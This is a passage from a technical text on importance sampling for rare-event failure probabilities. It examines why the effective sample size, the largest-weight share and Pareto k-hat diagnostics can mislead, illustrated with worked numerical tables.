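L = 100 × (0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6) = 8.23, and exp(L) ≈ 3,700.

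The variance criterion depends on the mean squared weight, which is

(0.7²/0.5 + 0.3²/0.5)^100 = 1.16^100 ≈ 2.8 million.

A tester who knew the true variance would therefore know that it takes 2.8 million draws to reduce the standard error to 1, which is as large as the quantity being estimated, and 280 million to reduce it to 10% of that quantity.

The tester sees something very different. Each row of the table describes runs in which no draw exceeds the count in the second column. The estimates and reported standard errors are averages over these runs, calculated as for the typical bad run at λ = 4.

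| Draws | No count above | Share of runs | Estimate (true value 1) | Reported standard error | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 65 | 41% | 0.16 | 0.06 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 68 | 40% | 0.37 | 0.09 | 17 |
| 100,000 | 71 | 53% | 0.62 | 0.11 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 73 | 43% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 1.7 |

The 95% interval computed from these figures excludes the true value in every row. With 1,000 draws, the estimate is almost 14 reported standard errors too low. The reported error barely changes as the sample grows a thousandfold, because each new record-high count raises the estimated variance by about as much as the extra draws reduce it. Chatterjee and Diaconis plotted a single run of up to a million draws and found the same pattern, with a reported error that stayed fairly small throughout.

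The true standard error is misleading in the other direction. With a million draws it is 1.7, which suggests that the estimate is worthless, yet a typical estimate is within about a quarter of the true value. Very rare draws with gigantic weights dominate the variance, and most runs never contain one. This is why Chatterjee and Diaconis base the sample size on L. But exp(L) is also only a rough guide. The fluctuation s is 3.9, so the required sample size ranges from 77 at L − s to 182,000 at L + s, and the table shows that 10,000 draws are often far too few. The two criteria differ more in larger problems. With 1,000 trials instead of 100, exp(L) is about 10³⁶ and the mean squared weight is about 10⁶⁴.

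The mean squared weight is 1 plus the chi-square divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives necessary sample sizes from either divergence, depending on which class of functions the tester wants to average accurately. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives both necessary and sufficient sizes in terms of the chi-square divergence for bounded functions. As with exp(L), the tester has to know the divergence to use these results and can't safely estimate it from the sample. A rule by Vehtari and colleagues uses the tail index k instead.

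### Moments above the second

Specialists in rare-event simulation study how an estimator behaves as the failure becomes rarer. They let a rarity parameter ε, such as the failure rate of the system's components, go to zero. An estimator has bounded relative error if σ/μ stays below some fixed number in this limit. A fixed number of draws then gives a fixed relative accuracy however rare the failure becomes, and many papers treat this as the sign of a good proposal.

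The guarantee concerns the true σ, however, and the tester has only the estimate s. *Robustness Properties for Simulations of Highly Reliable Systems*, by Tuffin, L'Ecuyer and Sandmann, describes how, when failures are rare, s² often has a high probability of being orders of magnitude below the true variance and a tiny probability of being enormous. It is correct on average, but hardly any single run gives a value near the true variance. The rare draws affect the variance more than the mean because the variance depends on their squared weights.

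L'Ecuyer and colleagues therefore look at higher relative moments. The relative moment of order m is the mean of Yᵐ divided by μᵐ, and an estimator has bounded relative error when its relative moment of order 2 stays bounded. They argue that an interval's estimated width can be trusted only if some moment above the second is controlled. Comparing two proposals by their estimated variances may take a huge number of runs unless the fourth relative moment is bounded too.

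In the running example, the relative moments depend on λ but not on the threshold of 13.8. Raising the threshold to 30 would make failures about 11 million times rarer without changing the distribution of Y/μ. At λ = 1.5, the relative moment of order 2 is 1.33 and the relative moment of order 3 is infinite, whatever the threshold. The estimator therefore has bounded relative error, and a tester who checks only for that would approve this proposal even though s² has infinite variance.

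### Bounded normal approximation

When the third moment is finite, the Berry–Esseen bound on the error of the normal approximation is a constant times β/√n, where

β = (mean of |Y − μ|³)/σ³.

The estimator has bounded normal approximation if β stays bounded as ε goes to zero. The error in coverage is at most twice the Berry–Esseen bound, so it is then at most a constant times 1/√n, and the constant does not depend on how rare the failure is. Judged by this bound, a sample size that gives acceptable coverage for a failure rate of one in a thousand also gives it for one in a billion.

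This condition concerns the interval itself, whereas bounded relative error concerns only the accuracy of the estimate. It is sufficient for stable coverage but not always necessary, and the sample sizes it gives are very conservative. Tuffin and colleagues give 0.8 as a valid constant for the version of the theorem with a known σ. Since β is never below 1, guaranteeing coverage to within one percentage point would take at least 25,600 draws, even for data that are close to normal. The condition is more useful for separating proposals whose intervals stay valid as failures become rarer from those whose intervals may not.

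### A reliability model with a narrow, wrong interval

The four-component system simulated by Rubino and Tuffin shows what can happen without this property. It can break down by two routes, which are about equally likely in operation and start with the same, nearly certain first failure. On the longer route, two more failures follow, each with probability ε. The proposal raises both probabilities to 0.8, so it completes this route with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and each such draw has a weight of ε²/0.64. On the shorter route, one more failure, with probability ε², brings the system down. The proposal divides the 0.8 among the possible failures in proportion to their original probabilities, so this failure gets only about 0.8ε, and the weight is about ε²/(0.8ε) = ε/0.8. At ε = 0.0001, this weight is about 8,000 times that of the longer route.

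These two weights are enough to calculate the true variance. To leading order, the relative variance per draw is 0.31/ε − 0.61, which grows without bound as ε falls. The table compares the half-width of a 95% interval based on this variance with the half-width that Rubino and Tuffin's program reported from 10,000 draws.

| ε | Expected draws on the rarer route | Chance of none | Reported half-width | True half-width |
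|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 80 | practically 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 0.001 | 8 | 0.03% | 34% | 35% |
| 0.0002 | 1.6 | 20% | 76% | 77% |
| 0.0001 | 0.8 | 45% | 1.5% | 110% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.008 | 99.2% | 1.5% | 1,100% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00008 | 99.99% | 1.5% | 11,000% |

The reported width is almost exactly right as long as the rarer route appears in the sample. At ε = 0.0002, we can infer from the published estimate of 6.48 × 10⁻⁸ that it appeared once. The common route contributes about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and one draw on the rarer route adds (0.0002/0.8)/10,000 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, for a total of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁸. Without that draw, the interval would already have been too narrow and missed the true probability.

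At ε = 0.0001 the sample contained no such draw. One such draw would have raised the estimate from 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, close to the true value of 2 × 10⁻⁸, and widened the interval so that it extended below zero. So at this ε the tester has a 45% chance of getting an interval that looks precise but excludes the true value, and otherwise gets one too wide to be of much use.

For smaller ε, the program almost always reports the same 1.5%. A tester who ran the simulation at several values of ε to check for bounded relative error would conclude that the proposal has it. Rubino and Tuffin explain that the program is in effect simulating a different system, one without the rarer route. That system breaks down with probability ε², and the proposal does have bounded relative error for it.

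The ratio β is about 1/√(0.8ε), or 112 at ε = 0.0001, so the Berry–Esseen bound is proportional to 1/√(0.8εn), where 0.8εn is the expected number of draws on the rarer route. The normal approximation therefore becomes reliable only when that number is large, whatever the total number of draws.

For reliability models of this kind, a tester can check the property without simulating anything. Suppose a route to failure has probability of order εᵃ in operation and of order εᵇ under the proposal, and the variance of Y is of order εᶜ. L'Ecuyer and colleagues quote a result of Tuffin's that bounded normal approximation requires

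b ≤ 3a/2 − 3c/4

for every route. Here the rarer route has a = 2 and b = 1, and c is 3. The right-hand side is 0.75, so the condition fails.

A stable variance estimate is an even stricter requirement. L'Ecuyer and colleagues give an example in which the failure probability is of order ε⁶ and one minor route has probability of order ε¹⁴, which the proposal raises only to order ε¹². A draw on this route has a weight of order ε², larger than μ by a factor of order ε⁻⁴. The route therefore contributes a term of order ε^(12 − 4m) to the mth relative moment. This term vanishes for m = 2, stays constant for m = 3 and grows without limit for m = 4. The estimator has bounded normal approximation, but the relative error of s² is unbounded. This instability does not harm coverage, because the minor route accounts for only about ε⁸ of the failure probability, whereas the missing route in Rubino and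 Tuffin's system accounts for half.

Their proposal is easy to repair once the tester knows about both routes. If it divided the 0.8 equally between the two failures that can follow the first one, the relative variance would be about 0.41 for every small ε, and 41 draws would give a relative standard error of 10%. But when the rarer route is absent from the sample, the tester cannot tell from the sample that a repair is needed, because the weighted failures look just as they would if that route did not exist.

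## Effective sample size and the share of the largest weight

Many testers judge a weighted sample by its effective sample size (ESS), the number of equally weighted draws it is said to be worth. The statistician Augustine Kong introduced the usual formula in a 1992 technical report:

ESS = (w₁ + … + wₙ)²/(w₁² + … + wₙ²).

The effective sample size equals n if all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 if a single weight is much larger than the rest. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) say in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that thousands of publications use it.

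Owen justifies the ESS formula by supposing that the weights are fixed numbers and the values to be averaged are independent with variance σ². The weighted average then has variance σ²/ESS, the same as a plain average of ESS values. In importance sampling, however, the weights are not fixed, and the formula does not account for the same draw x determining both the weight and whether the system fails.

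### From a ratio of variances to the formula

Kong defined the ESS as n times the variance of the plain-sampling estimate from n runs, divided by the variance of the self-normalised estimate from n weighted draws. Deriving the formula from this definition takes four steps, each with an approximation or an extra assumption. In these steps, f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

1. The definition compares variances and ignores the bias of the self-normalised estimate. This bias shrinks like 1/n, but in a small sample it can be large, and the ESS is then too high.
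2. The self-normalised estimate is a ratio of two random sums. A Taylor expansion approximates its variance by the mean of w(f − μ)² under p, divided by n.
3. Kong replaced the mean of this product by the product of the means, which is the mean of w under p times μ(1 − μ). The second factor is the variance of a single plain run, so it cancels against the numerator and leaves n/(mean of w under p).
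4. The mean of w under p equals the mean of w² under q. Sample averages take the place of the true means, and dividing by the squared average weight removes any unknown constant. The earlier steps had assumed that there was no such constant.

Elvira and colleagues found the last step written out only in a 2010 post on Robert's blog. Kong, Liu and Wong admitted in 1994 that the error in step 3 is not guaranteed to be small, but they liked the result because it does not involve f.

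For a rare failure, we can work out exactly what step 3 does. Let a be the average weight under p among failures, and b the average among all other cases. Without step 3, the ESS is

n/((1 − μ)a + μb),

and with it, the ESS is

n/(μa + (1 − μ)b).

The approximation swaps a and b. If μ is one in a million, the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on the weights of the failures, while Kong's formula, unless a is enormous, depends almost entirely on the weights of the other samples.

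### A poor ESS with a good estimate, and the reverse

*Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (Aditri, 2026) shows the effect of this swap in financial risk. Aditri modelled daily stock returns as Gaussian and estimated the losses exceeded with probabilities of 1% and 0.5%. The proposal was the same Gaussian, shifted to centre on the loss threshold. With about 10,000 draws, the ESS averaged 154 for the 1% loss and 91 for the 0.5% loss. Aditri took this decline as a sign that the proposal fitted the true, heavier-tailed losses less and less well.

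But the largest weights in this set-up belong to days with gains, which don't contribute to the probability of a loss. If we apply the same formula only to the draws beyond the threshold, the exact calculation for a shifted Gaussian gives ESS values of about 2,700 and 2,500 for the two tail probabilities. Their standard errors are about 1.6% and 1.7%, so both estimates are good. The ESS also could not have measured the fit to the true losses, because the weights depend only on the Gaussian model and the proposal. It was therefore identical for all three true distributions in the study.

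The more dangerous error is a high ESS when the estimate is poor. Elvira and colleagues give the example of plain sampling, where the proposal is the operating distribution itself. Every weight is 1, so the ESS is n even if no run fails, but the relative error grows without limit as the event becomes rarer.

In that example Kong's formula agrees exactly with his definition. But the definition compares the sample with plain sampling, which is impractical for rare failures, so reading the ESS as a number of plain runs can be misleading. Owen gives an example in which a software project has ten tasks with exponential durations and takes 18 days on average. He estimated the probability that it takes more than 70 days. His first proposal made every task four times as long on average. With 10,000 draws, the ESS was 4.9 and one draw had 43% of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks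 on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, and took 200,000 draws. The estimate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 1.1%, and the ESS was 7,470. That many plain runs would contain a quarter of a failure on average. Owen calculated that the variance was about 1,200 times smaller than with plain sampling, which makes the sample equivalent to about 240 million plain runs.

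### Computing the ESS on failures only

Elvira and colleagues suggest putting the function back into the formula. For a failure probability, this means using the weighted failures Y in place of the weights:

ESS on failures = (Y₁ + … + Yₙ)²/(Y₁² + … + Yₙ²).

Under plain sampling this is the number of failures in the sample, which is a sensible measure of how much the tester has learned. With the zero-variance proposal it is n.

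The table applies both versions to ten draws. Two systems, A and B, receive the same ten inputs but fail on different ones.

| Draw | Weight | Weighted failure, A | Weighted failure, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
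| Sum | 10 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Sum of squares | 29.22 | 0.06 | 4.02 |
| ESS | 3.4 | 6 | 1.2 |

The ESS over all draws is 3.4 for both systems. This is too low for A, where six failures contribute equally to the estimate of 0.06, and too high for B, where draw 8 contributes 91% of the estimate of 0.22. The reported standard errors are 27% of the estimate for A and 90% for B.

These standard errors follow directly from the ESS on failures. Apart from a factor of n/(n − 1),

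(reported standard error/estimate)² = 1/(ESS on failures) − 1/n.

If the ESS on failures is much smaller than n, an ESS of 100 means a standard error of about 10% of the estimate, and 400 means about 5%, so the ESS is easy to interpret but gives no new information to a tester who already has the standard error.

Agarwal, Vats and Elvira (2021), in *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling*, return to Kong's definition and estimate both variances for the quantity of interest. Their ESS can exceed n, and in Owen's example it would be about 240 million. They stop the simulation when the ESS passes a fixed bound. For a single quantity and 95% confidence, the bound is 15.4/ε², where ε is the permitted width of the interval divided by the standard deviation of one plain run. Rare failures require a very small ε. If μ is one in a million, a plain run has a standard deviation of 0.001,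 so ε = 0.1 permits an interval whose width is 100 times μ. A standard error of 10% of μ requires ε = 0.0004 and an ESS of 100 million, which is again the number of plain runs needed for that accuracy.

### The ESS is highest in the runs that miss

In the running example every draw is a failure, so the two versions of the ESS coincide. At λ = 4 with n = 1,000, the typical bad run has no draw beyond z\*, the point that one draw in a thousand exceeds. Its weighted failures average 0.823μ and their squares average 3.83μ², so

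ESS = 1,000 × 0.823²/3.83 = 177.

When the variance is infinite, the ESS is zero by Kong's definition, but the formula cannot return less than 1. Elvira and colleagues consider this failure to detect infinite variance a major defect. An ESS of 177 looks adequate, but it corresponds to the misleading 7% standard error from the same run.

The next table adds one large draw to this run, as in the earlier comparison of intervals.

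| Largest draw | Estimate | ESS | Does the 95% interval cover μ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none beyond z\* | 0.82μ | 177 | no |
| 75μ | 0.90μ | 85 | yes |
| 500μ | 1.32μ | 7 | yes |

The only run with a misleading interval has the highest ESS. A tester who repeats the simulation and keeps the run with the highest ESS will therefore tend to select an underestimate.

The ESS shares this flaw with the estimated variance, because its denominator is a mean square taken from the same sample. In Aditri's figures for 10,000 draws, dividing n by the true mean squared weight gives 45 and 13, far below the reported averages of 154 and 91. The theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis on the estimated variance does not formally cover the ESS, because the ESS divides by the estimate of μ instead of μ.

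A tester can learn more by following the ratio ESS/n as the sample grows. If the variance is infinite, the average squared weight has no finite limit, so the ratio tends to zero, as Agarwal and colleagues remark about their own version. These are the figures for typical bad runs at λ = 4:

| Draws | ESS | ESS/n | Reported standard error, relative to estimate | Actual shortfall, relative to μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
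| 1,000 | 177 | 18% | 6.8% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 655 | 6.5% | 3.8% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 2,260 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 7,510 | 0.75% | 1.1% | 3.2% |

Ten times as many draws only slightly more than triple the ESS, whereas with a finite variance it eventually grows in proportion to n. A tester who checks only that the ESS is rising would miss this. The slow growth is harder to spot when k is only just above 1/2. At λ = 2.25, the ratio of ESS to n in a typical bad run falls from 44% at 1,000 draws to 31% at 10,000, which a tester could easily mistake for noise.

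### The largest-weight share

The alternative that Chatterjee and Diaconis propose is the largest weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

Q = max(w₁, …, wₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ).

Under their criterion, n is large enough if the average of Q over repeated samples of size n is below a threshold such as 0.01. Because Q lies between 0 and 1, even a moderate number of repetitions gives a usable average. To compute Q over all draws, the tester needs only the weights and does not have to run the system. For a rare failure, it is better to compute Q on the weighted failures, for the same reason as before, but this requires a run for every draw in every repetition.

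Xi'an calls the share of the largest weight, Q, a sort of inverse effective sample size (ESS). For any set of weights, the ESS lies between 1/Q and 1/Q². A share below 1% therefore implies an ESS above 100, but the converse does not hold.

The argument for the largest weight's share uses the required sample size exp(L) from the previous section. R is again the weighted failure relative to μ, and P_F is probability under p restricted to failures. Suppose n is well below exp(L).

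- The largest R in the sample is close to the value a that one draw in n exceeds, so P(R ≥ a) is 1/n.
- Failures with R up to a make up a share P_F(R ≤ a) of the failure probability, so the n sampled values of R add up to about nP_F(R ≤ a).
- Since a is well below the typical R under P_F, most of the probability P_F(R ≤ a) comes from values close to a. Such values are about a times as likely under P_F as under the proposal, so P_F(R ≤ a) is at most about a × P(R ≥ a) = a/n.
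- The sum is therefore at most about a, which is the size of the largest value alone.

When the sample is too small, the largest weight makes up a substantial part of the sum. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove this for Gibbs measures, a family of distributions from statistical physics, provided there is no abrupt phase transition between the proposal and the target. In their binomial example, they averaged over 500 samples at each sample size. The share was large in small samples, where the estimated standard error was misleadingly low.

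They also prove a general bound showing that the largest weight has a small average share when the estimate is accurate, but the bound is too weak to use. It contains an unknown constant C, and even if the estimate's average error is one in a million, the bound only limits the average share to 0.19C.

### The share in the running example

At λ = 4 with n = 1,000, a draw at z\* has a weighted failure of 44μ, about 5% of the sum. The share averages about 10% over repeated samples because a few contain a much larger weight. Both figures are far above 1%, so the share is a correct warning to the tester. This is also true in the typical bad run, where the share averages 3.6% although the ESS is 177.

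An objection to using Q from a single sample is that it varies a great deal. In this example, its standard deviation is about as large as its mean. Q is below 3% in one run in ten and above 21% in another one in ten. Chatterjee and Diaconis deal with this by averaging Q over several samples. For random self-avoiding paths on a 10 × 10 grid, they used 31 samples at each size, and the average was above 20% at 1,000 draws and minuscule at 100,000.

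Repeating the run takes many more draws, so testers will be tempted to rely on a single sample. At λ = 4, a single run has a 50% chance that the largest weight's share of the total is below 1% after about 1.3 million draws, but the average share across runs doesn't fall that low until about 30 million. The runs that fall below 1% early are mostly those without a very large weight, and these runs also underestimate μ.

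Even when the share of the largest weight correctly indicates that the estimate is accurate enough, the confidence interval can be unreliable. In a bad run of a million draws at λ = 4, the largest weight is at most about 0.8% of the sum. The estimate is only 3% too low, which may be acceptable, but the 95% interval still excludes μ. The same problem occurs with light tails. At λ = 1.25, the average share drops below 1% at about 290 draws, where the skewness correction still lowers the coverage of the upper bound by about three percentage points.

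### When every weight in the sample is equal

Chatterjee and Diaconis themselves give an example in which the share of the largest weight fails as a diagnostic. The proposal chooses uniformly among N points. The target gives probability 1/(2N) to each of the first N − 1 points and the remaining probability, just over half, to the last one. The first N − 1 points each have weight 1/2, and the last has weight (N + 1)/2.

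With N = 1,000,000 and n = 1,000, the last point is missing from 99.9% of samples, and every weight in those samples is 1/2. The estimate of the total probability is 0.5 instead of 1. Yet the estimated variance is zero, the ESS is 1,000 and the largest-weight share is 0.1%, so all three diagnostics take their best possible values. Averaging the largest-weight share over many samples hardly helps, because one sample in a thousand contains the last point, and its share of 99.9% raises the average only to 0.2%.

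Other formulas based on the weights cannot solve this problem. Martino, Elvira and Louzada (2016), in *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures*, construct many alternatives to Kong's formula, some using the entropy or the Gini coefficient of the normalised weights. One of their families has 1/Q as a limiting case. They require every such measure to equal n when all the weights are equal, so each would give an ESS of 1,000 for the sample of 1,000 equal weights. Elvira and colleagues describe a more extreme case. Some algorithms resample their draws in proportion to the weights and then set all the weights equal, which makes the ESS n even if all n draws are copies of a single one.

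The same thing happens in the four-component reliability model of Rubino and Tuffin when a sample contains no draws from the rarer route. At ε = 0.0001, such a sample of 10,000 draws has about 6,400 failures of equal weight, so the ESS on failures is also about 6,400 and the largest share is 0.016%, but the estimate is half the true value. A single draw from the rarer route cuts the ESS to 3.2 and raises the largest share to 56%.

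At this ε the average share is 26%, so a tester who repeats the simulation will notice the problem. At ε = 10⁻⁶, however, the average share is 0.8%, which passes the check because it is below the 1% threshold, even though nearly all samples miss the rarer route.

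## The Pareto tail index of the weights

The effective sample size and the largest-weight share summarise only the weights in the sample, so a tester has to extrapolate to learn about larger ones. Extreme value theory makes this possible because the largest values in most samples follow one family of curves, whose shape depends on the tail index k. Fitting such a curve to the largest weights gives an estimate of k, written k-hat. Vehtari and colleagues turned this estimate into a diagnostic and a method for stabilising the weights. The best-known package that computes k-hat, loo, has been downloaded more than three million times.

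### Why the largest weights follow a generalised Pareto distribution

Choose a high threshold u, keep only the weights above it, and call the amount by which a weight exceeds u its excess. If the weights follow a power law, as in the running example, the probability that an excess is larger than y is

((u + y)/u)^(−1/k) = (1 + y/u)^(−1/k).

Other tails give other curves. With an exponential tail the probability is e^(−y/σ), where the scale σ does not depend on the threshold. If the weights are uniform between 0 and b, it is 1 − y/(b − u). All three are cases of a single formula:

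P(excess > y) = (1 + ky/σ)^(−1/k).

The power law has σ = ku, the exponential tail is the limit as k approaches 0, and the uniform distribution has k = −1 and σ = b − u. This is the generalised Pareto distribution, and its density is

f(y) = (1/σ)(1 + ky/σ)^(−1/k − 1), or (1/σ)e^(−y/σ) when k = 0.

When k is negative, the distribution ends at y = −σ/k. In the running example, k is negative when λ = 0.5, for example, where the weighted failures are uniform and the formula k = 1 − 1/λ gives −1.

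This family appears so widely because it keeps its shape when the threshold rises. Suppose the excesses over u follow the formula, and raise the threshold by v. Dividing the probability of exceeding v + y by the probability of exceeding v gives

(1 + ky/(σ + kv))^(−1/k),

which is the same distribution with the same k and a new scale. If the excesses settle into some limiting shape as the threshold rises, that shape has to survive a further rise, and only the generalised Pareto family does. In the 1970s Pickands, and independently Balkema and de Haan, proved that the excesses do approach it under conditions that most textbook continuous distributions satisfy.

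A tester usually cannot verify these conditions for the weights, so Vehtari and colleagues treat them as a working assumption. They also interpret k-hat more modestly, to mean that the sample is statistically indistinguishable from one of the same size drawn from a distribution with tail index k-hat.

Econometricians had already used the same limit to test whether the weights have a finite variance. Koopman, Shephard and Creal (2007), in *Testing the assumptions behind importance sampling*, fitted the distribution to the largest weights and tested k = 1/2 against larger values. They applied the tests to a model of 5,693 daily S&P 500 returns. The tests firmly rejected a finite variance when the model had normally distributed shocks, but not when it had Student t shocks.

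These tests need large samples. In one of their experiments the target is a standard normal distribution and the proposal is a normal distribution with a quarter of its variance, which makes k equal to 0.75. The likelihood-ratio test, applied to the 100 largest of 10,000 weights, detected the infinite variance in only 34% of repetitions. With the 1,000 largest of 100,000 weights it did so in 99%. (The paper also proposes a Wald test, but the printed statistic changes if one multiplies all the weights by a constant, so its results are hard to interpret.)

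The null hypothesis of the tests is that the variance is finite, so a small sample tends to pass. An earlier test by John Monahan uses infinite variance as the null hypothesis, which is the more cautious choice for a safety claim.

### Fitting the tail and smoothing the weights

The procedure of Vehtari and colleagues, Pareto smoothed importance sampling, has six steps for a sample of n weights.

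1. Take the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of 0.2n and 3√n, rounded down. This gives 20 weights for n = 100, 94 for n = 1,000 and 300 for n = 10,000.
2. Use the largest of the remaining weights as the threshold u.
3. Estimate k and σ from the M excesses with a fast approximate Bayesian method by Zhang and Stephens. Then pull the estimate of k towards 0.5, as if ten further tail observations had pointed to that value. At n = 100 this moves it a third of the way, and at n = 1,000 about a tenth.
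4. Replace the M weights, in order of size, by the values one would expect for M ordered draws from the fitted distribution. The jth smallest becomes u + (σ/k)((1 − (j − 1/2)/M)^(−k) − 1).
5. Lower any replacement that exceeds the largest raw weight to that weight.
6. Warn the user if k-hat exceeds the smaller of 1 − 1/log₁₀(n) and 0.7.

A larger M reduces the noise in k-hat but brings in weights too small to follow the limiting curve. Vehtari and colleagues chose their rule by experiment and found that the results depend little on its exact form. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same smoothing to methods that repeatedly reweight a population of draws.

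In the running example at λ = 4 with 1,000 draws, the largest smoothed weight is (μ/λ)(2n)^k, or about 75μ, if the fit is exact. A run whose largest draw is 500μ gives an estimate of 1.32μ before smoothing. Reducing that draw to 75μ lowers the estimate to about 0.90μ.

The same correction does little to improve the estimate in the typical bad run, in which no draw lies beyond z\*. The largest raw weight in such a run is below 45μ, and the cap in step 5 prevents the smoothed weights from exceeding it. The estimate therefore stays near 0.82μ.

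Smoothing thus removes the rare large overestimates but leaves most of the underestimates. The overestimates and underestimates balance in the raw estimator, so the smoothed estimator is biased low, which is the unsafe direction for a failure probability. With the exact values of k and σ and no cap, the bias at n = 1,000 is 1% of μ for λ = 2, 5% for λ = 3 and 10% for λ = 4. The cap lowers the estimate further.

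In return, the variance becomes finite. Vehtari and colleagues prove this for an idealised version with k and σ fixed in advance, and also prove that the bias disappears as n grows.

An older method by Edward Ionides caps each weight at √n times the average weight. At λ = 4 with 1,000 draws, the cap is about 32μ and the bias is about 15%. In simulations of exponential distributions, the smoothed estimator had a smaller error than the raw and truncated estimators, except at k = 0.5, where truncation did slightly better at intermediate sample sizes.

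### The thresholds and the required sample size

The rule for the sample size follows from how large the biggest weight in a sample tends to be. If weights exceed t with probability t^(−1/k), the largest of n weights is around n^k. Smoothing acts roughly like a cut-off at that value, and for k above 1/2 it has two effects:

- The part of the mean beyond the cut-off is of order n^k × 1/n = n^(k − 1). This is the bias.
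- The second moment up to the cut-off is of order n^(2k − 1). Dividing by n and taking the square root gives a standard error that is also of order n^(k − 1).

Both errors are therefore a constant times n^(k − 1). Vehtari and colleagues require n^(k − 1) to be at most 10%, which gives a minimum sample size of

n = 10^(1/(1 − k)).

In the running example, 1 − k equals 1/λ, so n^(k − 1) is exactly n^(−1/λ), the share of the failure probability beyond z\*. On average, one of the tester's n draws lands in that region. The minimum sample size is 10^λ, at which the share is exactly 10%. For λ = 4, this is 10,000 draws, whereas the criterion of Chatterjee and Diaconis, exp(L), gave only 5 for the same proposal.

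Solving for k turns the rule into a threshold for a given sample size:

k ≤ 1 − 1/log₁₀(n).

The threshold is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000, 0.75 for 10,000 and 0.8 for 100,000. The number 10 is an ad hoc choice that agreed with their experiments. It also gives an approximate effective sample size of n/10^(k/(1 − k)), which is always 10 at the minimum sample size. At λ = 4 with 1,000 draws, this formula gives 1, whereas Kong's formula gives 177 in a typical bad run.

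The upper limit of 0.7 is instead based on numerical calculations by Vehtari and colleagues. They found that, whatever the sample size, the standard error is the larger part of the total error when k is below about 0.7, and the bias is the larger part when k is above it. A tester can estimate the standard error from the spread of the weights, but not the bias. So when k is above 0.7, the reported error becomes too small, though more draws can still improve the estimate.

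They checked this on regression models for the levels of 105 proteins in 283 breast tumours, using importance sampling to predict each tumour from the others without refitting the model. When they compared the results with actual refits, the reported standard errors were accurate for k-hat below 0.7 and too small above it. Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, tested several methods on 37 combinations of models and data sets and concluded that smoothed importance sampling can be trusted only if every k-hat is below 0.7.

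A k-hat below the threshold does not validate the normal interval. With 1,000 draws, the threshold is 0.67. Peng found that at that tail index and sample size, the ordinary 95% interval covered the true mean in only 78% of samples. Smoothing changes the interval as well as the estimate, but the threshold is based on the size of the estimate's error, not on the interval's coverage. *Post-stratified importance sampling* calls k-hat a useful sign of whether to trust an estimate, but not a calibrated statement of its uncertainty.

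### Fitting the tail to failures only

For rare failures, k-hat computed over all draws is misleading for the same reason as the effective sample size. Vehtari and colleagues recommend computing k-hat for the product of the weight and the quantity of interest. Here that product is the weighted failure Y. For quantities that can be negative, they fit both tails and take the larger k-hat, but Y has only an upper tail.

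One adjustment is necessary. If 1,000 draws contain 50 failures, the 94 largest values of Y include 44 zeros, and a Pareto curve cannot describe them. The tester should discard the zeros first and apply the rule for M to the number of failures instead of n. This does not change the tail index, because

P(Y > t) = P(failure) × P(Y > t given failure),

where the probabilities are under the proposal, and the first factor is a constant. The minimum sample size needs more care. It then refers to the number of failures, so a proposal that produces failures in 10% of its draws needs ten times as many draws.

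Vehtari and colleagues advise against smoothing the products, because smoothing the numerator and denominator of the self-normalised estimator separately introduces extra bias. The ordinary estimator of a failure probability has no such denominator, so a tester can smooth the weighted failures directly.

The number of failures required depends on how precisely the tester needs to know k. For maximum-likelihood estimates, Koopman and colleagues quote results by Richard Smith that give a standard error of

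(1 + k)/√M.

| Failures in the sample | Tail values M | Standard error of k-hat at k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.10 |

With 100 failures, k-hat is barely precise enough to distinguish a harmless tail from one heavy enough to make the estimate unreliable. Separating a tail index of 0.3 from one of 0.7 by two standard errors takes about 580 failures, and separating 0.5 from 0.7 takes about 9,300.

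### How noisy k-hat is

Measurements in practice agree with the formula. In *High variance in PSIS Diagnostic*, a forum thread about the probabilistic programming library Pyro, a user computed k-hat repeatedly for the same model and data. Eight values from 1,000 draws each ranged from −0.16 to 0.25. Over 100 repetitions, the standard deviation of k-hat was 0.19 with 100 draws, 0.10 with 1,000 and 0.06 with 10,000. For a tail index near zero, the formula gives 0.22, 0.10 and 0.06.

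At λ = 4, the true k is 0.75 and the minimum sample size is 10,000 draws. With only 1,000 draws, the threshold for k-hat is 0.67 and its standard error is 1.75/√94, or 0.18. By the normal approximation, k-hat falls below the threshold in 32% of runs, so the warning fails to appear. Pulling the estimate towards 0.5, as in step 3, raises this to 36%.

These failures are most common in the runs where a warning matters most. A bad run lacks the largest weights, so its tail looks lighter. Fitting the generalised Pareto distribution to the running example cut off at z\* gives a k of about 0.61 instead of 0.75. As a result, roughly two-thirds of the bad runs produce no warning, compared with about 15% of the others. Even so, k-hat is more informative here than the effective sample size, which is highest in the bad runs.

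The next table gives the approximate chance of a warning for several proposals, without the adjustment towards 0.5.

| λ | True k | Minimum sample size | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws | 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100 | 14% | 1% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1,000 | 50% | 36% | 27% |
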